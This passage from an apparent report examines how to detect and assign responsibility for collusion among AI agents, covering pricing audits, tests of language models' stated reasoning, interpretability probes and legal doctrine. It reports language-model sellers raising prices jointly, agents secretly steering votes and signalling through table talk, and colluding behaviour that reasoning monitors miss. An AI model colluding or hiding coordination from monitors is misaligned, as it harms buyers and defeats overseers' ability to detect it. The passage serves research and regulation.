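where *k* is the number of possible prices, *P* is the highest price, *ε* is the margin of error, *α* is the chance of a wrong result, and *π* is the lowest probability the program ever gives to any price. With ten prices, each with at least a 1% chance in every round, a margin of 5% of the highest price and a 5% chance of error, *T* is about 6.8 billion. A shop that changed its price every second would need more than 200 years. Because the test adds the margin of error to the seller's regret, a seller with a much shorter record fails however honestly it priced. Hartline and colleagues list a less demanding test as a task for future work.

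Other honest sellers fail the test because they never try certain prices, perhaps because they prefer 2.99 to 3.00. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, remove the requirement to try every price. Where sales data are missing, their version assumes the figures least favourable to the seller, and the seller passes if its regret is low even then.

Colluding sellers can also pass the audit if the auditor doesn't know their costs. A seller passes if any cost within a set range would make its prices reasonable. If that range includes 3.25, both shops pass at 5.5 with no regret. The 2025 paper found the same problem with Q-learning programs, which showed high regret when the range was narrow and accurate but low regret when it extended far above their true costs.

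The shops that misjudged their customers would fail the audit even though they hadn't coordinated. Hartline and colleagues accept this but argue that the requirement is fair because there are good pricing programs that can pass it. A failed audit is therefore a reason to make a seller fix its program, but it is weak evidence of collusion.

### Reading what the agents write

A language model can write out its reasoning before it sets a price, so an investigator might read that reasoning. Lee and Park tested this idea with nine models in the simulated market that Fish and colleagues had used. They compared the influences each model mentioned with the statistical links in its prices and sales. They also compared each model's stated attitude, cooperative or competitive, with its pricing.

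With two sellers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 98% of the extra profit that a monopolist could make. It stated its cooperative intent in its reasoning, so anyone who read that reasoning could have spotted the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5 captured 56%, although it gave the most accurate account of what influenced its prices. An investigator who took accurate reasoning as a sign of good conduct would have suspected GPT-5 least. None of the six open models used cooperative language, but one, Mistral 7B, still captured 18%.

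Across the nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between how accurately a model described its reasoning and how much it colluded. Their subtitle's claim that monitoring reasoning "cannot detect" collusion is too strong, given how plainly Sonnet described its own intentions. The evidence better supports their narrower conclusion that reading the reasoning can't be the only safeguard. Their measure of behaviour is also crude. It counts a price as cooperative only if it is higher than the rival's last price, so two sellers that both keep charging the monopoly price would count as neutral.

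### Looking inside the models

Agents can also hide what they are doing from anyone who reads their messages. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) looked instead at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They set up committees of four agents and told two of them to steer the vote in secret. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the colluders' activations from the honest agents', and used five methods to combine the four agents' results into one group score.

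They measured accuracy as the chance that a collusive group scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On committees discussing subjects the probe had not seen in training, the best method scored 1.00 for all four models tested. On six new kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or talking up a stock, the best method averaged between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the model. No method was best in every case, so an investigator wouldn't know in advance which one to trust.

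In a blackjack game, one agent counted cards and signalled the count to another through ordinary table talk. The best probing method scored at least 0.99 at detecting this for every model. Claude Sonnet read the conversations, with some examples of committee collusion as a guide, and caught only 11 of 20 cases.

All those agents had instructions to collude. Agents that coordinate without being told to are more like the pricing programs, and the probes did much worse at detecting them. Rose and colleagues used a task in which two agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check properly. At least one agent behaved collusively, by the researchers' count, in 229 of 480 rounds, and the agents' text revealed it in only two of those. The best of the five methods scored 0.73, and three did no better than chance. Rose and colleagues caution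 that some of these agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded, in which case there was less collusion to find.

Probes also require access to every agent's activations. A company that runs all the agents has this access, and so does a developer whose model they all use, but an outsider who suspects five competing firms of coordinating usually doesn't.

### How many alarms would be real?

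Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. On the new kinds of task, the best method for one model caught 38% of collusive groups when Rose and colleagues set it to flag 1% of honest ones. Suppose a regulator had a test for markets with the same error rates, and applied it to 10,000 markets, of which 100 are collusive:

| | Collusive | Not collusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
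| Flagged | 38 | 99 | 137 |
| Not flagged | 62 | 9,801 | 9,863 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 38 of the 137 alarms (28%) are real, and the test misses 62 collusive markets. A more sensitive test wouldn't necessarily help. One that caught 90% of collusive markets but flagged 5% of honest ones would produce 90 real alarms and 495 false ones.

The regulator can raise the share of alarms that are real by testing only markets with few sellers and similar software. If 10% of those markets are collusive, 81% of the original test's alarms will be real. It can also run a second test on the 137 flagged markets. If that test catches 80% of the collusive ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 30 real cases and 5 false ones remain.

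That calculation assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If an unusual jump in costs sets off both tests, the second will repeat many of the 99 false alarms. A regulator should therefore pair methods that use different evidence, such as a price screen and an examination of the programs. Even then, an alarm is a reason to investigate but is far from legal proof.

### From prices to robots and vehicles

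Some of these methods could work for robots if adapted. Suppose three owners hand over their robots' logs for thirty evenings, and the robots blocked all three doors on twenty of them. An investigator could combine the first robot's Monday with the second's Tuesday and the third's Wednesday, then repeat this with many other mixtures. The mixed evenings preserve each robot's habits but remove any reactions to the other robots. If all three doors are blocked on only about seven of every thirty mixed evenings, the robots' positions probably depend on one another.

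The weather could cause a false alarm if all the robots shelter in doorways when it rains, so the investigator should mix only evenings with similar weather. The method would also miss an agreement that the owners made once and never changed. If each robot always takes the same door, every mixed evening looks exactly like a real one.

Moving one robot aside is equivalent to forcing a price cut. In version B of the doorway example, the investigator would have to move both robots in a doorway.

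On a road, almost every vehicle reacts to the one in front, and a truck that closes a gap may only be following its cruise control. A better test for coordination would compare what trucks do when a car is trying to merge with what they do when the ramp is empty.

The audit is the hardest method to apply to robots and trucks, because they don't usually have a single measure to maximise, such as profit. An investigator could still ask whether a robot would have done its job equally well from somewhere else. If it regularly waits in a doorway when a corner just as close to its next task is free, its owner should be able to explain why.

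All of this requires logs that can be combined. If two owners' clocks differ by one second, a truck doing 80 km/h will appear 22 metres out of place, and the combined record could show a wide gap between trucks that were 10 metres apart. The logs also have to use the same map and cover the same period, and owners may refuse to share them for commercial reasons. Even accurate, compatible logs from every robot may not record the person whose way was blocked.

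Roadside cameras like those in the Nashville traffic experiment avoid some of these difficulties because they could show how often a gap closed in front of a merging car, whoever owned the vehicles. An investigator would still need the owners' messages or programs to find out why the gaps closed.

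## Who is responsible when no single agent could have prevented the harm?

Suppose an investigator has shown that the six robots in version B of the doorway example were working together. The person in the room wants to know who is to blame, but each operator still answers that moving their own robot would have made no difference. Whether that is a good excuse depends on what "responsible" means.

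Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use one of the most common definitions. An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have made sure that the outcome did not happen, whatever the other agents did. The idea is that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. (The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this principle its usual wording in 1969, in a paper that argued against it.)

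To launch American Minuteman missiles, the President has to give the order, and two officers sitting 12 feet apart have to turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. But if the President orders a launch and one officer doesn't turn the key, nobody is responsible for the missiles staying where they are, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch. Naumov and Tao call this a responsibility gap.

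In the doorway example, suppose each robot can only stand in its doorway or keep clear, and all choose at the same time. In version A, any robot that keeps clear guarantees an exit, so all three are responsible for the trap. In version B, a robot that keeps clear doesn't guarantee one, because its partner may still block the doorway, so none of the six is responsible. Neither are their operators, if each controls one robot.

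Making the robots choose one after another doesn't solve the problem. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe American states where a prisoner on death row is spared only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If neither supports clemency, the prisoner dies and nobody is counterfactually responsible, whichever decides first. A doorway in version B works the same way, since it opens only if both robots keep clear.

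Other responsibility gaps close when agents take turns. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a dance team has to send a man and a woman in matching colours, but Ann, Bob and Charles dress separately and turn up in red, white and blue. None of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann had dressed last, knowing what the men were wearing, she could have matched one of them, and she alone would be responsible for the mismatch.

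### Does somebody have to be in charge?

Naumov and Tao study yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows all the earlier moves. They prove that such a procedure leaves no gaps in responsibility if and only if, on every path the decision can take, some agent at some point can settle the outcome alone, either way. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship. In one example, a dean can decide a question or hand it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No committee member can guarantee a result, but the dean could have chosen either one and so is responsible for whatever the committee decides.

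Half of the proof is easy, because an agent who could have chosen either outcome could have prevented the one that occurred. For the other half, suppose a procedure has no gaps, and that at the first moment when anyone can guarantee an outcome, one agent can guarantee an open exit but not a blocked one. While that agent acts to keep the exit open, no other agent can gain the power to guarantee a blocked exit. Nothing ensures that the agent will gain this power itself, so the decision can end with an open exit without anyone ever having been able to guarantee a blocked one. Nobody is then responsible for the exit being open, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure has no gaps.

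As that last step shows, the theorem covers gaps in responsibility for good outcomes as well as bad ones. In Version A, no robot can guarantee a block, so nobody is responsible when the person has a way out, but this gap is harmless. There is no gap in responsibility for harm if, on every path that leads to it, someone could have prevented it. Version A meets this condition with nobody in charge, so the theorem is a weaker argument for putting one agent in control than it first appears.

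The result also depends on there being only two outcomes. With three, an agent may be able to prevent any one of them without being able to guarantee any, which closes every gap without a dictator. Responsibility also depends on what the agent knew. Naumov and Tao hold an agent responsible only if he knew how to avoid the outcome. If Bob draws the short straw, he isn't responsible, because he could have drawn the long one but didn't know which it was. An operator in version A can't use this excuse, because keeping clear would have left an exit wherever the other robots were.

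### Giving the same decisions to different agents

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, count only gaps in responsibility for harm and ask whether different owners would eliminate them. In their example, three factories stand among three lakes. Factory 1 must dump its waste in lake A or B, factory 2 in B or C, and factory 3 in C or A. If two of them use the same lake, its fish die.

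The factories act in order, each knowing what the earlier ones did. Suppose factory 1 chooses lake A and factory 2 chooses lake C. Factory 3 now has to kill the fish in one of those lakes. Factory 2 could have chosen lake B instead, but factory 3 might then have chosen lake A and killed the fish there. None of the three could have guaranteed that all the fish would live, so none is counterfactually responsible.

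If one company owns factories 2 and 3, it can always send their waste to the two lakes that factory 1 didn't use, so it is responsible whenever fish die and there is no responsibility gap. If one company owns factories 1 and 2 instead, the gap remains, because factory 3 can still ruin any plan that company makes.

Ownership matters in the same way in version B. Suppose three operators have two robots each. If each operator's robots stand in the same doorway, any operator could have guaranteed an exit, so all three are responsible. If each operator's robots stand in different doorways, no operator could have opened a doorway alone. The robots occupy the same places either way, so anyone who wanted to avoid blame would choose the second arrangement.

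This remedy could be worse than the problem when the agents are sellers. A single owner of every shop in a town would clearly be responsible for high prices, but could also charge the monopoly price.

Reassigning control can also make more than one agent responsible. In a larger version of the example, there are six factories, four of them can reach each lake, and fish die only if all four use the same lake. Suppose one AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either agent can put one load in each lake. The other can then add at most two loads to any lake, for a total of three, which is too few to kill the fish. Since either agent could have prevented the harm alone, both are responsible if it happens. Mohsen and Naumov call this peer oversight and recommend it as protection against a single agent that makes mistakes or goes rogue.

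They prove that if any assignment of the decisions makes at least *k* agents responsible for every harm, some assignment does so with just *k* agents, and they give a method for finding one. The method is fast relative to the size of a map of all the ways the decision could go, but that map can double in size with every two-way choice. Thirty robots that each make one such choice could produce more than a billion combinations. Jiang and Naumov show that when a compact formula replaces the map, checking for gaps is very hard in general.

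Naumov and Tao's *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) treats having several responsible agents as a problem to solve, because it can lead to a "circle of blame" in which each party points to another. Before any harm has happened, though, two agents who can stop it are surely better than one, provided that neither relies on the other to act. The protection is also weaker if the two agents are copies of one model, since whatever leads one to poison a lake may lead the other to do the same.

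### Two ways of dividing responsibility

A yes-or-no test treats an operator in version B like someone who was never in the building. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use degrees instead. An agent that helped cause an outcome has a degree of responsibility of

1 / (*N* + 1)

where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every supporter was decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one supporter's vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6.

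Each robot in version A is decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1. In version B, a robot becomes decisive once its partner is gone, so *N* is 1 and its degree is 1/2. The degrees add up to 3 in both versions and aren't shares of a whole.

The Shapley value, a standard tool from game theory, does give each robot a share of the responsibility. If the robots arrive one at a time, the one whose arrival closes the last exit gets all the responsibility. A robot's Shapley value is the average responsibility it gets over every possible order of arrival. The robots within each version are interchangeable, so each gets 1/3 in version A and 1/6 in version B.

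That differs from dividing by the number of robots. Suppose two of four robots are in the north doorway and one is in each of the other two doorways. A north robot closes the last exit only if it arrives third and its partner arrives last, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders.

| Robot | Counterfactually responsible? | Degree | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, each of three | Yes | 1 | 1/3 |
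| Version B, each of six | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Four robots: each of the north pair | No | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Four robots: each of the other two | Yes | 1 | 5/12 |

The degree of responsibility measures how close an agent came to being decisive, so it helps in judging the agent's excuse. The Shapley value is more useful for splitting a fixed total, such as a bill for compensation. Adding the same number of robots to each doorway lowers both values for every robot. With ten robots in every doorway, each has a degree of 1/10 and a share of 1/30, so people can reduce each robot's measured responsibility by building a trap with far more robots than they need.

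There is some evidence that degrees of responsibility match how people judge group members. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which a modified version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgements better than two rival models. But people don't necessarily assign responsibility the way they should.

Real outcomes are often uncertain, and *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley value to such cases. Suppose, for example, that two automated cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance, so the risk of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

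The first car's decision not to brake raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second car brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it doesn't. The average increase is 0.64, which is the first car's share. The second car's share, calculated the same way, is 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided by braking.

The first car gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. That seems fair between two cars in bad weather, but the same formula would give a car with no working brakes a share of 0 and assign all the avoidable risk to the other car. The calculation leaves out whoever sent the car out without working brakes. Mu and Najib don't present their shares as a measure of moral responsibility.

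### Causing harm without being at fault

Even under counterfactual responsibility, someone who did nothing wrong can be responsible for a harm. Jiang and Naumov describe a driver who correctly braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. He could have prevented the collision by driving on, whatever the lorry driver did, so by the definition he, rather than the lorry driver, is responsible for his broken neck.

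*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) sets three conditions for holding someone morally responsible for an outcome: they chose freely, their conduct was a cause, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. All six robots in version B meet the joint-causation condition in the working test for collective coercion, which is based on the paper's test for a cause. So an operator can't show that they caused nothing by arguing that the harm would have happened anyway.

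However, an agent can cause a harm without being at fault for it. Braham and van Hees discuss herders who together ruin a shared pasture, although there is nothing wrong with grazing a cow. Whether adding one more cow is a fault depends on how many are already there. Similarly, parking a robot in a doorway is innocent in an empty building, but much less so when the operator can see that every other exit is blocked. Bernstein goes further in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, arguing that leading theories of causation can't capture the causal differences that matter to moral judgement.

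One way to bring fault into the definition is to ask whether each agent did its best. Mohsen and Naumov give the example of three people who all vote, by paper ballot, to kill a cat. None of them could have saved it alone, but most of us would blame all three. On a "best-effort" account, each is responsible because a vote to spare the cat could only have helped. Likewise, keeping a robot out of a doorway could only have helped the person in the room, so all six operators in version B are responsible, and the gap disappears.

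This is probably the best reply to the operators' excuse, but it has limits. Mohsen and Naumov point out that it makes sense only when everyone acts once and at the same time. Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte have studied a probabilistic version, in which an agent falls short if it doesn't minimise the expected chance of harm. An operator who is certain that the other five robots will stay put hasn't fallen short, so coordination provides an excuse on this version too.

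An investigator could then look at the operators' earlier decision to agree on the plan. At that point, each may have been unsure that the others would go along with it, and refusing might have lowered the chance of a trap. An investigator has no such agreement to examine when robots merely adjust to one another.

### Can the group itself be responsible?

Even if no member could have prevented the harm alone, the members together might have been able to. In Naumov and Tao's *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018), a group is to blame for an outcome if its members had some joint course of action that would have prevented it. In version B, the two robots in the north doorway are such a group. Any larger group that includes them also qualifies, even one with a seventh robot that was charging in the corner, so it makes sense to look for the smallest such groups.

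Which groups can guarantee an exit depends on what the robots can do. If every robot can go to any doorway, the north pair can't guarantee an exit, because the other four could cover all three doors. Any four of the six robots could guarantee one by keeping clear, but no smaller group could.

Two strangers who could have opened a door together may have had no way to arrange it. Likewise, it would be odd to blame two operators as a group when neither knew the other existed. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter standard, under which a responsible group must be an agent with its own way of forming judgements and acting on them.

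Suppose a committee will block a door only if it believes that the room is empty and that the door isn't a fire exit. It votes on the two questions separately. One member believes both things, one believes only the first, and one believes only the second. Each belief has a majority, so the committee blocks the door, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. According to Braham and van Hees, Pettit holds that a group can be responsible when none of its members is. He worries that if we blame nobody, people will organise themselves to do harm without blame. Braham and van Hees think it is too soon to conclude that no member is responsible before properly analysing what each member did and could have done. The committee members could at least have objected to the voting rule.

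*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* counts a group as one agent if treating it as a single agent pursuing a goal successfully predicts what it does, including how it responds to changes. The researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much to pollute. They then altered the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. When the countries used the median vote, the prediction error was 88.6% lower than if the researchers had predicted no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error was 9.3% higher than that baseline. The same people can therefore resemble a single agent under one voting rule and not under another.

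If each robot stayed in its doorway whatever happened, there would be little reason to treat the robots as one agent. If a robot from elsewhere in the room moves to fill each gap that opens, treating them as a group that is keeping the exits shut helps predict what they will do. But being predictable in this way doesn't make a group a suitable target for blame. A company has money to pay compensation and can change its rules, whereas six robots with no information about one another have no shared money and no way to apologise as a group.

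### The people behind the software

Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. In version B, passing it to six separate owners doesn't solve the problem, because no single owner could have prevented the harm either. Responsibility is easier to assign if someone controlled more than one robot. If all six run the same navigation software, its supplier could have guaranteed an exit with a rule against stopping in doorways. A building manager who let all six into the room could have guaranteed an exit by admitting only two, since two robots can't block three doors.

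Whoever divided the robots among the operators may also bear some responsibility. Mohsen and Naumov describe second-order responsibility, a notion Qi Shi introduced in 2024. It applies when nobody is counterfactually responsible for a harm, but some agent could have ensured that somebody would be. A manager fits that description well if they gave each operator robots in two different doorways when they could have assigned one operator to each doorway.

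The supplier may reply that it never imagined six robots in one room. Chockler and Halpern treat this as a question of blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

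If a supplier thought its robots would block every exit in one building in a thousand, its blame for any particular building would be only about 0.001. But if it supplied ten thousand buildings, it should have expected this to happen in about ten of them. Chockler and Halpern add that what an agent should have known may matter more than what it did know, and a supplier with that many customers has good reason to find out how likely such a blockage is.

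Looking further back for someone who could have prevented the harm eventually produces absurd results. Braham and van Hees mention a puzzle about a neighbour who promises to water a plant and forgets. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, but nobody blames her, because she had nothing to do with it. Being able to prevent a trap is therefore not enough to make a supplier or manager responsible. They must also have some duty to the people in the room, and the formulas can't establish that duty.

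If the six robots come from six suppliers and only react to one another, no supplier could have prevented the harm alone, just as no robot could. The building's manager is then the best candidate for responsibility, because managing a building usually includes keeping its exits usable. A public square may have no manager, and the only body that could have guaranteed a way out may be the authority that decides what robots are allowed to do there.

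## How does the law treat lawful acts that add up to a wrong?

Traders and polluters have long argued in court that their own part made no difference, and shipowners, union officials and people who post abuse online have raised related defences. Courts and legislatures have responded differently in different branches of law, and some of their responses would work much better than others on robots.

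### A hundred wheelbarrows

In the English case *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), several people acting independently kept obstructing a right of way. They objected that the man entitled to use it couldn't say how much of the obstruction each had caused. Lord Justice James replied that the man didn't have to. One wheelbarrow left on a path may inconvenience nobody, but if a hundred people each leave one, the path can become useless, and it is no defence for any one of them that his wheelbarrow does no damage by itself.

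The case belongs to the law of nuisance, which protects people's use of land. By the same reasoning, the operators in version B of the doorway example have no defence if the person has a legal right to use the doors.

In *Lambton v Mellish* (1894), two rival caterers played organs near a man's house. Mr Justice Chitty said that if each knows what the other is doing, and the total is a nuisance, a court can stop either of them. Probe International's *Appendix B*, a set of case summaries, describes a brick-burner called Selfe who argued that other people already polluted the local air. The judge didn't accept that this gave him a licence to add to it.

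American law also addresses harms that would have happened even if any one participant had not taken part. In *Corey v Havener* (1902), two men on motor tricycles rode noisily past a horse, one on each side, and frightened it. A Massachusetts court held both liable, although they hadn't planned it and nobody could tell how much each had contributed. The American Law Institute's 2010 restatement of tort law gives the example of three people who carelessly lean on a car at the edge of a cliff and send it over, when any two would have been enough. Under the restatement, all three are causes. They are liable only because they were careless, though, so an operator with no reason to expect other robots might not be liable.

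Nuisance also requires an existing right. In *Bradford v Pickles* (1895), a landowner diverted water under his own land, apparently to make the city of Bradford buy him out. The city lost because it had no right to the water until it reached the city's land, and Pickles's motive didn't matter. In the terms used earlier, the law has already fixed the moral baseline for a nuisance claim, so nuisance can cover a blocked path but not a high price.

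### Combining to injure someone

Pickles's spite did not make his conduct unlawful, partly because he acted alone. English law is stricter with groups, under a rule called lawful-means conspiracy. Three decisions of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, established how the rule works.

In *Mogul Steamship v McGregor, Gow* (1892), shipping firms in the China tea trade offered rebates to customers who used only their ships, and cut their rates to drive out a competitor. The competitor sued and lost because the firms aimed to keep the trade for themselves. In *Quinn v Leathem* (1901), union officials wanted a butcher near Belfast to dismiss his non-union men. He offered to pay for them to join, but the officials refused and pressed one of his main customers to stop buying from him. The butcher sued and won because the judges concluded that the officials intended to injure him.

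*Crofter Hand Woven Harris Tweed v Veitch* (1942) made explicit that a combination using only lawful means is wrongful if its predominant purpose is to injure the victim, but not if the injury is a by-product of pursuing its own interests. Dockers on the Isle of Lewis, on their union's instructions, refused to handle yarn for tweed makers who bought it cheaply from the mainland. They broke no contract by refusing. The tweed makers lost access to the port and sued, but the claim failed because the union mainly wanted to protect its members' wages in the island's mills.

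That makes the rule a poor fit for most cases in which pressure builds up from software. A landlord whose delivery robots clutter the stairs wants signed leases, and sellers who keep prices high want money. The harm to tenants or buyers is a means to those ends, not the predominant purpose. If the agents merely adjust to one another, there may be no combination at all.

The rule also depends on how many legal persons are involved. Lord Diplock called it anomalous in *Lonrho v Shell* (1981), because two corner grocers acting together can conspire but a single supermarket chain can't, even though the chain can do a competitor far more harm. Six robots with one owner can't conspire either, because the owner is the only legal person involved.

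### A way out of landlocked land

Property law has the most direct answer to Nozick's worry about a man whose enemies buy all the land around him. Under article 682 of the French Civil Code, an owner whose land has no adequate access to a public road can demand a passage across a neighbour's land, in return for compensating the neighbour for the damage. The route should normally be short and cross where it does the least harm.

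The owner doesn't have to prove that the neighbours coordinated, meant any harm or did anything wrong. It also doesn't matter whether any one of them made a difference. A French judge applying a similar rule about rooms to version B would only have to work out which doorway could be cleared with the least disruption. The compensation helps too, because the robots in that doorway may have had a legitimate reason to be there.

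English law is narrower, and lets a court infer a right of way by necessity only when an owner divides land and leaves one plot without access. The court presumes that the parties meant the plot to be usable. In *Nickerson v Barraclough* (1981), the Court of Appeal based the right on the parties' intentions and rejected public policy as a wider basis. The rule does not help the owner of a landlocked plot if the surrounding plots never had the same owner as that plot.

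### One message each

French criminal law used to define harassment as something a person does repeatedly, so a thousand people could each send a victim one abusive message without any of them committing the offence. A law of August 2018 extended the offence to people who act together, or at one person's instigation, even if each acts only once. It also covers people who act one after another without any arrangement, if they know that their messages form part of a repetition.

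The best-known convictions came in the Mila case. In January 2020, Mila, a 16-year-old girl, posted a video insulting Islam and received a large volume of abuse, which continued after she posted another video in November. Her lawyer estimated that she received about 100,000 hateful messages in total. Thirteen people from around France stood trial in Paris in June 2021. The following month, the court convicted eleven of them and gave them suspended prison sentences of four to six months.

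Some of the messages contained death threats, which were already crimes, so this was not a pure case of harmless acts adding up. The case also shows how few participants such a law can reach. But the 2018 wording avoids a problem that defeats conspiracy law, because prosecutors do not have to find an organiser or an agreement. Knowledge of the other messages is often easy to prove on a public page, where anyone can scroll down before posting.

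The fifty users whose assistants each send a software maintainer a polite weekly reminder would be harder to convict. Because the messages are private, the users can't see how many others the maintainer receives. The French offence also requires that the victim's living conditions worsen in a way that affects their health. If the maintainer publicly asked for the reminders to stop, the users could no longer say they didn't know.

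### Prices that rise together

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but not high prices themselves. A hotel that watches its rivals and matches their rates without any agreement is generally acting lawfully, even if every hotel in town does the same. Agreements are also easier to prohibit, because a judge can order firms to stop meeting in secret but can hardly order them to ignore one another's prices.

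Plaintiffs therefore need "plus factors", evidence that suggests an agreement behind the parallel prices. *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), decided by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, lists three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. The judges concede that in a market with few sellers, the first two may show only that the sellers are watching one another.

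Courts can sometimes infer a conspiracy from what each participant knew about the others. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator in Texas wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight on every letter, and demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. They largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that the distributors had spoken to one another, because each knew that the plan needed the others to take part. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) reports that US agencies have applied this idea to software. In the agencies' view, an invitation to act together can be enough to show a conspiracy if others accept it through their conduct, such as by signing up with a common provider.

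### The same software in two cities

Courts have now tested that view in two cases about casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City. Both cases concern programs that recommend room rates, made by a company called Cendyn. Cendyn claims in its marketing that users accept the recommendations 90% of the time.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), Las Vegas hotel guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, and argued instead that the hotels' separate software licences, taken together, had raised prices. The judges said that antitrust law provides no way to evaluate independent agreements "in the aggregate". They compared Cendyn, which licensed the software, to a market research firm. Several hotels might learn from such a firm that guests like to sleep late, and all charge for a late check-out, but each would still want to take the others'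 customers.

The man in *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873) had a right to use the path, so the judge could add up the obstruction caused by a hundred wheelbarrows. A judge could add up the effects of a few licences just as easily, but hotel guests have no right to a competitive price. The law protects them by banning certain agreements, so they have to identify a banned agreement. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, objects that the decision exempts a whole category of agreements from the usual inquiry into whether they harm competition. The guests took that argument to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports.

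In July 2026, the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal of the Atlantic City guests' lawsuit, becoming the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim past that stage, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). Unlike the Las Vegas guests, these guests hadn't given up the claim of an agreement. They also alleged that the software combined each hotel's private, current data with its competitors' before recommending a price, and that every hotel knew this. The Las Vegas guests hadn't alleged this, and the Ninth Circuit noted that its analysis might have changed if they had.

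The guests cite suggestive figures showing that the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while room revenue rose by about 22%. Casinos have a strong reason to fill their rooms because guests gamble. In 2017, casino revenue made up about 72% of the Atlantic City industry's total, and rooms only 11%. Yet the hotels allegedly kept to the rates that Cendyn's software recommended, and Cendyn allegedly scored them on how often they overrode it.

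The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion for hotels keeping prices up in these conditions. That seems too strong, since the simulated sellers kept prices high through inertia. But the judges had to assume that the guests' allegations were true, and the guests will need much better evidence later in the case.

The hotels' supporters had asked whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formula are conspirators too. The Third Circuit answered that a spreadsheet doesn't pool competitors' secrets. The court borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, about "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from everyone in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. The test works well for shared software, but it doesn't cover sellers whose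 separate programs learn not to undercut high prices, because those sellers need no go-between.

### Rules aimed at the tool

The largest American dispute is about RealPage, whose software recommends rents. ProPublica investigated the company in 2022, dozens of tenants sued, and the Justice Department filed its own complaint in 2024. Prosecutors said one landlord had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. RealPage says its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

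In November 2025, RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the company may train its models only on data at least 12 months old and may not report rental data to subscribers for any area smaller than a state. It pays no penalty, and the settlement contains no finding of wrongdoing. Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) adds that the company must stop using competitors' non-public information to determine rents. The settlement also requires it to accept a court-appointed monitor and to help with the case against landlords that used its software.

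These terms make it harder for landlords to coordinate through one product, and a monitor can check compliance without proving anyone's state of mind. They don't restrict programs that watch public prices, and the language models in the pricing experiments needed no other information.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers more. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price, with no exception for public data. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It separately bans coercing someone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends, but doesn't define "coerces". This second ban protects sellers who want to charge a different price, and benefits customers only indirectly. AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case, because plaintiffs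 no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action.

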